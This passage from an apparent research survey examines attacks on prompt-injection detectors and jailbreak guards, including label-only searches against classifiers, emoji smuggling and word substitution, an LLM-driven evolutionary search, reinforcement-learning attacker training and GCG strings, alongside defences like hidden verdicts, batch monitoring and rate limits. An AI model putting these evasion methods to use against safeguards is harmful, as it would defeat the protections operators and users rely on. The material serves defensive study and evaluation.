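Knowing which component blocked a query may explain only part of the gap between 71% and 33%, because the two attacks also differed in the pipeline they were optimized on, the feedback they used and the amount of computation (roughly $1,000 worth against $30). McKenzie and colleagues did not run the same attack with the blocking component hidden, so the size of the effect of this information is unknown.

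They suggest several ways to hide the guard's verdict. Refusals should look the same whichever component caused them, for example by having the target model write them all. Every query should pass through all the stages, even after one has flagged it, so that response time doesn't reveal the verdict. To make attacks less likely to transfer, developers should train the guard on private data and avoid releasing it or a closely related model, either as open weights or as a separate moderation service.

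An operator who runs every stage pays for the target's answers to queries that the application will refuse anyway. In an agent, the target also receives an email that the guard has already flagged, so the operator has to make sure the target can't call any tools during that run.

### One bit per query, at the price of many flags

Hiding everything except the guard's label slows a search but may not stop it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that an automated search could defeat strong commercial guards by learning only whether each query was flagged. Against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with biological weapons, the search needed about 660,000 queries and $330. The search dealt only with the classifiers, so Davies and colleagues added a human-written jailbreak to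 overcome the target model's own refusals. They say the method took months to develop.

The researchers ran the search on accounts exempt from bans. They expect that the repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. They conclude that a provider can't rely on judging each interaction alone and should add "batch-level monitoring", which looks for patterns across many queries. Hundreds of thousands of blocked queries are hard to explain as ordinary use, even though any one of them may be a false alarm.

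Earlier research on image filters had already put a price on flags. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's cost, because a flagged query can cost the attacker an account. They write the cost as

$$Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

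Suppose, for example, that half of the 660,000 queries were flagged, the provider closed an account after 100 flags, and each replacement account cost $5. These three figures are invented. The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts and pay $16,500 for them, 50 times the original $330.

In the label-only image attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues examined, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. Attackers can lower this share by making more queries that pass. If 1,024 steps separate a forbidden image from a distorted version that the filter accepts, an attacker who keeps halving the interval finds the filter's boundary in ten queries, about five of them flagged. One who starts from the accepted version and moves one step at a time may need hundreds of queries, but only the last is flagged.

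Their new attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, one of them needed 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the attack it was based on. Another version cut flagged queries by less than half but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes this approach for treating unflagged queries as if they barely mattered, which can lead to millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. It proposes attacks that adjust to how much worse a flagged query actually is for the attacker than an unflagged one.

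Text can't be changed smoothly from one version to another, so these factors don't carry over to prompt injection, but the trade-off still applies. A monitoring system that only counts flags will therefore miss an attacker who makes many harmless-looking queries for each risky one.

### Attackers who can see earlier responses

A chatbot's answer gives an attacker more information than a guard's label does. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much attackers gain from seeing earlier answers. In its benchmark, a language model plays the attacker in 21 scenarios, such as hiding a false score in text that a reviewing assistant processes. The benchmark has no separate guard, so the results concern only hijacking the language model. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier inputs, the target's answers and the scorer's feedback, while the target starts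 each round with no memory of earlier ones.

Three models played both roles, with 315 contests for each target.

| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The abstract by Jain and colleagues on the conference's website gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

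An evaluation that stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks. However, more rounds also give attackers more chances to succeed by luck. At a 1.0% success rate per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, not far from Gemini's 16.8%. The table alone therefore doesn't show that the attackers learned from the responses.

In a separate test on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its own earlier attempts and the target's answers with one that could not. Each had 15 attempts. The attacker with the history won 13 of 36 contests, and the one without it won none.

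Memory helps the target too. In another test on three scenarios, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a target that forgot each attempt and 17 of 54 against one that remembered them. They won only 8 when their instructions were rewritten to suit a continuing conversation. Many applications can't use this defence directly because they process each incoming document in a fresh session. They would have to store the record of earlier attempts outside the session, as monitoring across queries does.

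These numbers come from simulated tasks without tools, and the controls cover a few chosen scenarios. An attacker who sees only "blocked" would also get less information than these attackers did.

### Practising on a copy

An attacker can practise on their own subscription to the product the victim uses, sending emails to their own account and observing what the assistant does with them. The victim's security team sees none of these attempts, but the company that runs the product might.

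An input that works on a copy of the target may still fail on the original. Jain and colleagues saved the series of inputs from each of 62 successful contests and replayed each series three times against every target. The series succeeded in only 67.2% of trials on the model they were made for and in 11.8% on the other two. Because each trial replayed a whole series, a single planted email might succeed less often.

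Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but inputs that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses may therefore do better to practise on a more resistant one, but the evidence comes from a small number of inputs.

If the victim's guard is an open model, the attacker can download a copy and query it as often as their computer allows, without fees, flags or bans. An open guard can also help an attacker target a closed one. Hackett and colleagues, for example, used an open model to rank the words most worth changing. McKenzie and colleagues note that some companies sell access to their moderation classifiers as a separate service, which attackers can also use to test inputs.

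An attacker can also train a model to imitate the system under attack. Huang and colleagues' small proxy, described earlier, reproduces a guard's scores. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) imitate a commercial system's guard and target model together. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on feedback from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and generated new prompts where the imitation and the original disagreed most. They report agreement above 92% on the systems' rules, for less than $85 in fees.

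That agreement comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values, which is weak evidence about how a guard distinguishes a harmless email from an injection. Other results suggest that the copy was rough. On jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard gave ChatGPT's answers an average toxicity of 0.025 and the imitation's 0.201. On injection prompts the two were closer, at 0.164 and 0.219. Yao and colleagues measured how well the imitation matched the original but not whether inputs that fool one also fool the other, so the copy's low price doesn't show that it would help an attacker much.

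An imitator has to query the real system to collect training data, and the provider can intervene at that stage. Yao and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of queries, giving vaguer refusals, and changing the guard's policies over time.

### What defenders can withhold, and who pays for it

Every measure that withholds feedback from attackers also withholds it from some honest users. The examples below come from providers that screen their customers' requests for misuse, and the attacker in each is a customer.

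According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a policy category, such as cyber or biological harm, and a short explanation. Developers can use the category to retry the request automatically on another model. An attacker learns from the same response that a safety classifier declined the request, and on what subject. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, which makes those queries more expensive without cutting off access. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and it applies only in categories where Anthropic measures few false positives. Benign security work, for example, is not charged when the cyber classifier refuses it.

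Honest users who get an unexplained refusal have to guess what caused it. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes getting a warning that didn't identify the prompt or the rule involved, and no longer knowing how to continue ordinary work on logins and backups. The post illustrates why support staff and customers push for explanations that would also help an attacker, though one complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

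With prompt injection, an operator can treat the sender and the user differently. The sender of a blocked email has no right to a reply, so the operator loses nothing by staying silent. The user needs a notice when the assistant leaves out a message, or they may miss a real invoice. But an attacker who tests on their own account is also the user and sees the notice.

**Delayed enforcement.** A provider can record suspicious queries and act later, so the attacker can't tell which query caused the penalty. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a system that temporarily revokes access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain also get errors on individual requests, perhaps because OpenAI has less of a record to review afterwards.

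Delay alone would be a poor defence against injections, since a single email that gets through can leak data. The application has to block an injected email before the target reads it, but the operator can still delay penalizing the account and keep secret how many flags trigger a penalty.

With a rate limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, a search of 660,000 queries would take 660 days from one account but less than a week from 100. A company whose assistant reads 10,000 documents a day would hit the same limit early each day. Limiting only flagged queries interferes less with honest customers, but how much less depends on how often the guard raises false alarms.

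**Account bans.** If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of benign documents, that company would collect 100 flags a day and lose its account on the first day under the hypothetical ban rule above. Bans can also affect people who did nothing to cause them, because OpenAI may suspend an entire organization that hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. If the organization uses identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Customers can appeal if they need access back before the seven-day period ends. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may flag legitimate security research.

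A monitor could detect these searches better by comparing the flagged texts instead of just counting them. An automated search tends to submit thousands of slight variations on one text, while an honest company's false alarms come mostly from unrelated documents. Grouping similar texts across accounts would also make it harder for the attacker to avoid detection by registering new accounts. But to compare texts, the provider has to store customers' documents or some compressed form of them, and many businesses will object to that. If the guard is an open model, the attacker can run the whole search on their own hardware, and the provider will see only the finished email.

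## Published attacks on named prompt injection detectors

Two studies from 2025 attacked detectors that companies sell or give away, and published results for each product. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues altered known attack prompts and counted how often the detectors missed them. Nasr and colleagues searched for new injections that got past a detector and also made an agent carry out the attacker's task. Both teams call their result an attack success rate, but only Nasr's rate requires an attack to work on the agent as well as evade the detector.

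### Altered characters and substituted words

Hackett and colleagues, from Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard, tested six detectors. Azure Prompt Shield, a commercial service from Microsoft, returns only a label. The other five are open models whose scores the attacker can read: both versions of Protect AI's detector, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, Vijil Prompt Injection, and Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect. Their test prompts were 476 injections from a public dataset and 78 jailbreaks.

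Twelve of the attacks change characters. Some replace letters with digits or look-alikes, add accents, or turn the text upside down. Two others hide the text completely. "Emoji smuggling", for instance, stores it in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally control how an emoji looks.

Another eight attacks rank the words in a prompt by how much each affects the detector's decision, then misspell the top-ranked words or replace them with near-synonyms, rerunning the detector after each change.

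The table shows the share of injections that each detector labelled benign, averaged over the attacks of each type.

| Detector | Unaltered | Altered characters | Substituted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Meta Prompt Guard, version 1 | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |

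(The "unaltered" percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 650, the size of the set before the researchers removed its jailbreaks. They are therefore only roughly comparable with the other columns.)

NeMo Guard detects only jailbreaks. It missed 13% of them unaltered, 73% with altered characters and 65% with substituted words.

Injections with altered characters evaded the first version of Protect AI's detector 57 percentage points more often than the second. The gap was already 46 points on unaltered injections, most of which the first version missed. The second version detects known attacks much better, but its advantage shrinks when the attacker substitutes words, which raised its miss rate from 16% to 68%.

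Emoji smuggling evaded every detector every time. It contributes about 8 of the 20 percentage points in the second version's average evasion rate for character changes, and the other eleven methods average about 13%. That is slightly below the rate for unaltered text, so most character changes didn't help the attacker. The detector may have learned to recognize injections despite the changes, or it may flag any text that looks odd. False positive rates would help distinguish these explanations, but Hackett and colleagues don't report any.

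The same gap affects the 3% figure for Meta's detector. The detector's very high threshold in Fairoze and colleagues' tests suggests that it also gave high scores to much benign text. Swapping a few words would rarely get a prompt past a detector like that.

### Word rankings borrowed from an open detector

Azure Prompt Shield returns no scores, so an attacker can't easily tell which words most affect its decision. Hackett and colleagues therefore ranked the words using the second version of Protect AI's detector, changed the prompts based on that ranking, and tested them on Azure.

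With the borrowed rankings, Azure missed an average of about 70% of injections across the eight word attacks, up from about 64%. Seven of the eight attacks improved, the best of them from 61% to 72%. An open detector can help an attacker evade a closed one, though the gain is modest and the attacker still has to query Azure to check each change.

The results for jailbreaks are much weaker evidence. The largest gain the paper lists is a relative increase of 33%, from 9 to 12 of the 78 prompts. Azure had missed 8 of them without any changes.

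### Whether the target can still use the text

According to the paper's abstract, the altered prompts keep their "adversarial utility", and Mindgard's *Bypassing LLM guardrails*, a summary on the company's website, says the character changes keep prompts understandable to the underlying model. Hackett and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's limitations section, where they write that they checked whether altered prompts still worked, but that measuring the effect on the target needs more rigorous work. They placed the detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini but give no hijack rates.

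In one published example, the attack replaces the word "sensitive" in a request for a patient's sensitive information with "specific". The detector then labels the request benign, but the request no longer asks for anything clearly confidential. With emoji smuggling, the target model receives a string of invisible characters and has to infer that they encode a message, so the technique may have a low hijack rate on many targets despite its perfect evasion.

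The printed injections also read like messages typed to a chatbot, with no separate user whose task they could divert. Even a full set of hijack rates for them would be little evidence of how often text planted in an email would hijack a model.

Hackett and colleagues told the vendors about the techniques between February 2024 and April 2025, and all the vendors agreed to publication. Hackett and colleagues don't report whether any vendor changed its product as a result. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in April 2025, undoes two of the twelve character changes, full-width letters and added spaces, through the clean-up steps that Chester found in its configuration.

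### A search that also has to hijack an agent

Nasr and colleagues, whose study later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, tested the detectors in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used for MELON. They used 80 cases set in a workplace chat, a travel service and an office suite. In a typical case, the user asks who is attending a calendar event, and the event's description contains text that the attacker planted to make the agent send an email. The detector checks what the agent's tools return. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the detector and the agent then carries out the attacker's action.

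The search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and repeats these steps:

1. A program picks some of the earlier attempts, including both strong and random ones.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives them with their scores and feedback, and writes eight new versions.
3. The attacker plants each version and runs the guarded agent.
4. The attacker sees the detector's label and confidence score, and what the agent did. Another language model turns this feedback into a score from 1 to 10.
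5. The program stores the best versions, keeping separate places for texts of different length and style so that one idea doesn't take over the pool.

The search stops after 800 queries at most. It depends on detailed feedback that a stranger who plants an email would not have.

In the table, "fixed attack" is a standard injection template that comes with AgentDojo, tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next four columns give the search's success rate against each target. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks that the Gemini agent completed across the whole benchmark.

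| Detector | Fixed attack | Search: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search: GPT-5 Mini | Search: Llama 3.3 70B | Search: Meta SecAlign | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% | 39% |

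In its Gemini results, the paper's text reports success rates above 90% against Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, Google's commercial service. The detailed table gives exactly 90% for two of the three and 94% for the other. That difference is only three of the 80 cases, so the ranking of these detectors means little.

With GPT-5 Mini as the target, the search succeeded more often behind Protect AI's detector (81%) than with no detector (75%). The detector probably didn't help the attacker, since the search's results vary a lot from run to run and the two percentages cover different cases. Nasr and colleagues left out some attack tasks for this detector because it removed the secret that the attacker wanted, which it had misclassified as an attack.

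PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it reduced the Gemini agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. When a detector wrongly removes a tool's result, the agent loses information it needs. PIGuard's developers had designed it specifically to reduce such false alarms. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its remaining resistance if an operator tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2 barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped very few attacks.

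Both studies tested the second version of Protect AI's detector. Hackett and colleagues evaded it with 20% or 68% of their altered injections, depending on the type of change. Nasr and colleagues both evaded it and hijacked the agent in 81% to 94% of cases, even though joint success is a stricter standard than evasion alone. Their search could rewrite the whole injection, while Hackett's team had to start from a fixed prompt and stay close to it. An operator therefore can't treat the evasion rate from a limited attack as an upper limit on the risk, because a stronger attack can have a higher joint success rate.

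### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in AgentDojo, then saw the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and whether the attempt had worked. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. Hundreds of their injections succeeded against the detectors, including 123 in what the researchers call the strictest setting.

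The researchers give detailed competition results for two of the four detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI. Participants attacked one scenario per detector on six model configurations, with and without the detector. In nine of these twelve comparisons, the share of successful submissions was *higher* with the detector. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without Prompt Guard 2 and 23.8% with it.

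A filter that only removes text is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack. A likelier explanation is that the submissions came from different people at different stages of learning. The scoring also rewarded short injections, so participants who found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The competition shows that people can beat these detectors, but its success rates don't measure how much protection the detectors add.

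Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the automated search on 29 scenarios that covered detectors and other defences. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. The participants had an advantage as a group, because hundreds of people could try different ideas while the search ran once per scenario.

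### Whether more detectors help

Nasr and colleagues also claim that their attacks work "even when multiple guardrails are combined", but they report no results for a combination, and elsewhere in the paper they say that they evaluated each defence in isolation.

Their claim is plausible for an attacker who sees every detector's score, since the attacker can search for an input that lowers all the scores together. It is unclear how much harder this would be than beating one detector. In the email competition, far fewer teams beat all the defences combined than beat the text classifier alone, which suggests that stacking defences can make attacks much harder without stopping them. But those defences included different kinds of guard, so the result doesn't show what several similar classifiers would add.

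Stacking detectors also combines their false alarms. The Gemini agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard alone. It would probably complete fewer with both, unless they block the same benign text.

### Tests from 2026

Researchers still test the open detectors from these studies. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes LLM Guard, a toolkit for scanning prompts and responses, as an example of a practical safeguard and runs it with the second version of Protect AI's detector. *Prompt Overflow* tests that detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 with inputs longer than they can process at once. Its final stage checks whether the target still carries out the instruction, a step missing from the published results of Hackett and colleagues.

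*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests eleven detectors on legal contracts containing planted instructions for the model that reviews them. The second version of Protect AI's detector and three others flagged nearly everything, while the Prompt Guard models flagged almost nothing. The pattern was similar in AgentDojo, where Protect AI's detector severely disrupted ordinary work and Prompt Guard 2 let most attacks through.

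The researchers found that a detector's score for a contract with an injection depended strongly on its score for the original contract. They therefore compared the two scores for each contract to see whether the injection itself raised the score.

By this measure, the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 did worse than chance. Its false positive rate was zero only because it flagged so little. A detector from Horizon Labs, trained to detect injections in documents, had the best score, but it mostly detected edits to the contract, whether or not they were hostile. No detector was better overall than a simple list of text patterns, and the researchers judged none of them usable for this task.

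Contracts are unusually hard for detectors because they consist largely of instructions and obligations, so a detector that fails on them may still work on ordinary email.

### What the published figures allow one to compare

The next table covers the two main studies. The range for Hackett and colleagues runs between the averages for character changes and word changes. The range for Nasr and colleagues covers the search on all four targets.

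| Detector and version | Study | What the attacker sees | What counts as success | Result | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield, tested by April 2025 | Hackett | Label | Evasion | 63–72% | Not reported |
| Protect AI, version 1 | Hackett | Score and label | Evasion | 77–95% | Not reported |
| Protect AI, version 2 | Hackett | Score and label | Evasion | 20–68% | Not reported |
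| Meta Prompt Guard, version 1 | Hackett | Score and label | Evasion | 3–70% | Not reported |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | Hackett | Score and label | Evasion | 15–88% | Not reported |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | Hackett | Score and label | Evasion by a jailbreak | 65–73% | Not reported |
| Protect AI, version 2 | Nasr | Score, label and agent's actions | Joint success | 81–94% | Not reported; large loss of ordinary tasks |
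| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Nasr | Score, label and agent's actions | Joint success | 75–99% | Not reported; little loss |
| Model Armor, 2025 | Nasr | Score, label and agent's actions | Joint success | 56–90% | Not reported; moderate loss |
| PIGuard | Nasr | Score, label and agent's actions | Joint success | 49–71% | Not reported; large loss |

Within each study, the detectors faced the same injections or attack tasks (apart from the tasks left out for Protect AI), so a reader can compare them as configured. But a detector may have a low attack success rate only because it blocks many inputs, including harmless ones. A fair ranking would set every detector to the same false positive rate, which neither study did. Azure is also hard to rank against the open detectors because the attacker could see only its labels.

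The percentages are not comparable between studies. The two Prompt Guard entries cover different versions and different attacks, so they don't show that Meta's second version is weaker than its first. The results for Azure Prompt Shield and Model Armor describe the services as they were in 2025, and Microsoft and Google may have changed them since.

### The value of stopping simple attacks

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge the usual argument for detectors, that they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence. Their fixed attack is a reasonable test of whether detectors stop unsophisticated attacks, since anyone can copy it from the benchmark.

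Without a detector, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard cut that rate to zero and Protect AI's detector halved it, but Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor lowered it only to 26% and 28%. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a detector, so the detectors had no successful attacks to block. The reply therefore holds only for some products, and only when the target model is vulnerable without a detector.

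Hackett and colleagues' results for unaltered injections are more favourable to the detectors. Four of the five injection detectors caught more than half of these prompts, and two caught about 99%. However, the prompts came from a public dataset, so some detectors may have been trained on them or on similar ones.

A detector can also delay a capable attacker. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries with no detector, 21 with Prompt Guard 2 and 46 with PIGuard. The extra queries matter mainly to an attacker who can't practise on a copy first.

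## Token-level strings and natural-language injections compared

The search by Nasr and colleagues produced injections in ordinary sentences, while the GCG attacks described earlier append strings that mostly read as nonsense.

A token-level string is a sequence of tokens that an optimizer chose because they lower a loss, whether or not a person can read them. In an injection, the string rarely appears alone. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that optimize only the separator between the benign data and the injected instruction. The instruction stays in plain words, so the attacker's goal is still visible to a guard.

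A natural-language injection is fluent text that gives the target a plausible reason to act, for example by presenting the attacker's task as part of the user's. People and prompted language models both write such text, and since at least 2024 researchers have also trained models to write it.

### Access and cost

GCG needs a model's weights, and the computation it takes varies greatly. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, allowed up to 24 hours for each 20-token string. Two of their three runs on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model still produced no string that worked on even one request.

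Newer methods need much less computation. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) optimized 120-token strings against GPT-OSS-20B. They reached a 50% success rate with just under $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per case on InjecAgent, and about $2.3\times10^{16}$ on a harder selection from AgentDojo. On hardware that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second, each case would take less than two minutes on InjecAgent and less than four on AgentDojo. However, each of these strings was optimized for a single case, while Meade and colleagues wanted one string that worked on 25 requests.

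Fluent injections need no weights. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that succeed. Their method, RL-Hammer, repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives a goal and writes eight injections.
2. A program plants each one in a tool's output and runs the target agent.
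3. An injection scores 1 if the agent makes the attacker's tool call with the right parameters, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes the attacker model more likely to write text like the injections that scored above the group's average.

The weight of each injection in step 4 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its score. If two of the eight succeed, each success has a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, no injection stands out and the attacker model learns nothing, which is what usually happens against a robust target. Wen and colleagues therefore train against an easy target at the same time and give partial credit for beating only one of the two. An attacker model trained on Llama 3.1 8B alone never succeeded against GPT-4o. With GPT-4o added to the training, it succeeded in 98% of test cases.

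A full training run sends about 99,000 queries to each target, with 310 goals, eight injections per goal and 40 passes through the data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might notice this and ban the account. After training, though, the attacker often needs no further queries, because the trained model tends to settle on one wording that fits almost any goal.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, use at most 260 queries for each pair of user task and attack goal. They ask GPT-4o-mini whether a new attempt looks more promising than the best one so far, which gives the attacker model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. On AgentDojo, their method succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best hand-written template. Against GPT-5 nano, the rates were 11% and 2%. But each pair needs its own search, so the 949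 pairs in the benchmark could take up to 247,000 queries.

### Perplexity filters

A simple guard against token-level strings measures how improbable a text is. A small language model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

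If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high, so a perplexity filter blocks any input that scores above a threshold.

Because perplexity is an average, a long document can hide a short attack string. If 380 tokens of ordinary text have a probability of 1 in 20 each, and the 20 tokens of an attack string have 1 in 10,000 each, the perplexity of the whole document is about 27, compared with 20 for the ordinary text alone. A filter that scores short windows would catch the string, but it would also flag web addresses, product codes and other harmless text that is hard to predict.

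Wen and colleagues ran four detectors on several kinds of injection. The table shows the share of each kind that each detector flagged. The last column gives the hijack rate with no detector, apparently on Llama 3.1 8B, since the figures match that model's results elsewhere in the paper.

| Injection | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard 2 | Protect AI, version 2 | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
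| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 23% | 31% | 31% |
| With a stock attack phrase | 0% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 46% |
| With a GCG string | 85% | 80% | 100% | 99% | 32% |
| RL-Hammer | 0% | 16% | 17% | 85% | 100% |
| RL-Hammer, also trained against the judge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The filter caught most of the GCG strings but no fluent text, not even the stock phrase that every other detector flagged. It therefore does little against natural-language injections.

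The table is a poor test of what token-level strings can achieve, because the GCG strings raised the hijack rate by only one percentage point over the plain request. The much stronger strings that Shilov and colleagues found might be easier or harder to detect. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already acknowledged, in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, that their own strings were vulnerable to perplexity filters. They had optimized those strings on Llama 2 with a variant of GCG.

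### Other tokenizers and small edits

An optimizer chooses a token-level string as a list of tokens, but the attacker has to insert it as text. A model with another tokenizer may split that text into different tokens from the ones the optimizer chose, which can weaken the attack. Many attacks also stop working after changes to a few characters, according to a 2023 finding by Robey and others that Meade and colleagues cite.

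Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their strings against five defences. One rewords the incoming text, another breaks its tokens into smaller ones, and the other three only mark off the data or remind the model of its task. The five defences cut attack success by an average of 32%. Since the markings and reminders consistently failed, rewording and retokenizing must have caused most of the drop. If the other three had no effect, these two would have cut success by about 80% on average.

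The attackers then optimized the string over many randomly altered versions of the input, so it had to work on all of them. This recovered most of the loss. Strings are therefore fragile when they are made for one exact input, and an attacker who expects edits can make a string more robust by searching longer.

Fluent text should survive rewording better, because its meaning stays intact. The evidence is indirect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their attacker model for varied output, it changed the wording and capitalization or added irrelevant questions at the start, and the attack success rate stayed between 97% and 100%. However, the model produced these variations while training against the target, so they don't show whether an injection still works after someone else edits it.

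### Three meanings of transfer

Studies use the word "transfer" for three different results:

- **Target to target:** an injection made to hijack one model also hijacks another.
- **Guard to guard:** text made to evade one detector also evades another.
- **Target to guard:** text made only to hijack a target also evades a guard that played no part in making it.

An attack must get past the guard and hijack the target model, so neither guard-to-guard nor target-to-target transfer is enough alone. An attacker who practises on an unguarded copy of the target needs target-to-guard transfer, and also needs target-to-target transfer if the copy isn't exact.

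### GCG strings from target to target

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG strings made on small open models jailbroke other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many readers concluded that the strings were universal.

Meade and colleagues re-tested whether strings transfer between models, using 13 open models as targets. They made three strings on each set of source models that had worked best in 2023, then measured how much each string raised the share of harmful answers. Some strings transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Strings made on one size of Llama 2 failed on the other. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

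The impressions differ partly because researchers count success differently. The 2023 study counted any answer without a refusal phrase, so a confused reply could pass as a jailbreak. Meade and colleagues had Llama Guard judge whether the answer was harmful. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) used the refusal-phrase rule and found strong transfer from Vicuna to Mistral. A string optimized for many requests at once succeeded on 88% of them on Mistral, compared with 51% for strings optimized for one request each. Transfer also depends on the receiving model. In the re-test, models trained on human preferences resisted almost every borrowed string, while some trained only on example answers did not.

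All of these are jailbreaks. Pan, Liu and Xiao (2025) tested injections in *OET*, using GCG strings to make models print a fixed phrase. Depending on the dataset, the strings succeeded 15% to 99% of the time on three open models, but 0% to 10% on GPT-4o-mini and 1% to 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper doesn't make clear which model the strings came from, so some of the high figures may reflect direct attacks rather than transfer. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, GCG strings transferred to GPT-4o succeeded at most 1% of the time.

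### Learned injections from target to target

The next table shows how RL-Hammer's injections transferred on InjecAgent. Each row is an attacker model trained against the named target and Llama 3.1 8B. Bold marks a target used in training, so only the other figures measure transfer. (SecAlign is the injection-resistant Llama model mentioned earlier, here in two sizes.)

| Trained against | SecAlign 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
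|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign 8B | 99% | 11% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | **98%** | 7% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 5% | **92%** | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 63% | 63% | **29%** | **72%** | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 63% | 5% | 0% | **92%** | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45% | 26% | 2% | 0% | 24% | **77%** |

The attacks transferred almost completely between two sizes of SecAlign and substantially in both directions between GPT-4o and Gemini, which come from different companies. But no attacker model trained against a different target succeeded against GPT-5 more than 1% of the time. Fluent text can transfer between architectures much better than the GCG strings did in the same study, but not reliably.

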